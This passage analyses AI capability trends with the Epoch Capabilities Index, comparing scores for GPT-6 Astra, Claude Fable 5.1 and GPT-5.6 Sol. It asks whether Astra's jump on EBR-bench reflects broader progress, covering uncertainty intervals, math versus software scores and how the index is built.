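A general index shows whether a model that jumped on one benchmark also improved elsewhere. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number per model. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

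Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of about 126. Astra scored 166 three and a half years later, an average gain of about 11 points a year. At that rate, four points would take about four months. METR was already testing Sol in June, and Astra came out in early September, so the four-point gain was somewhat faster than average, but not nearly as steep as the jump from single figures to perfect scores on EBR-bench. Most of that jump was probably specific to the game, which fits what Epoch AI found about the card.

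The four points are uncertain. GPT-4's interval runs from about 121 to 130, and scores move when Epoch AI adds new results. By late October, for instance, Epoch AI scored Fable 5.1 at 166. The average also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software score is the more relevant comparison for a benchmark of coding agents.

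EBR-bench is one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so a jump on it also raises a model's index score. The effect is probably small, but it could be larger for a new model with few other scores, since the index includes models with as few as four. Refitting the index without EBR-bench would give a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI also uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, which favours models that testers have tried in more ways.

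Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against the index, with a line showing the score expected from a model's general ability. If Astra scored far above the line with the card but close to it without, the card would account for nearly all of its unusual success. If it stayed well above the line without the card, it would have some other advantage at this kind of game.

Progress in 2026 may still have sped up. In November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. This is better evidence of faster progress than a result from any single game, because the index combines many benchmarks and only a few of them can have had anything like an overpowered card.
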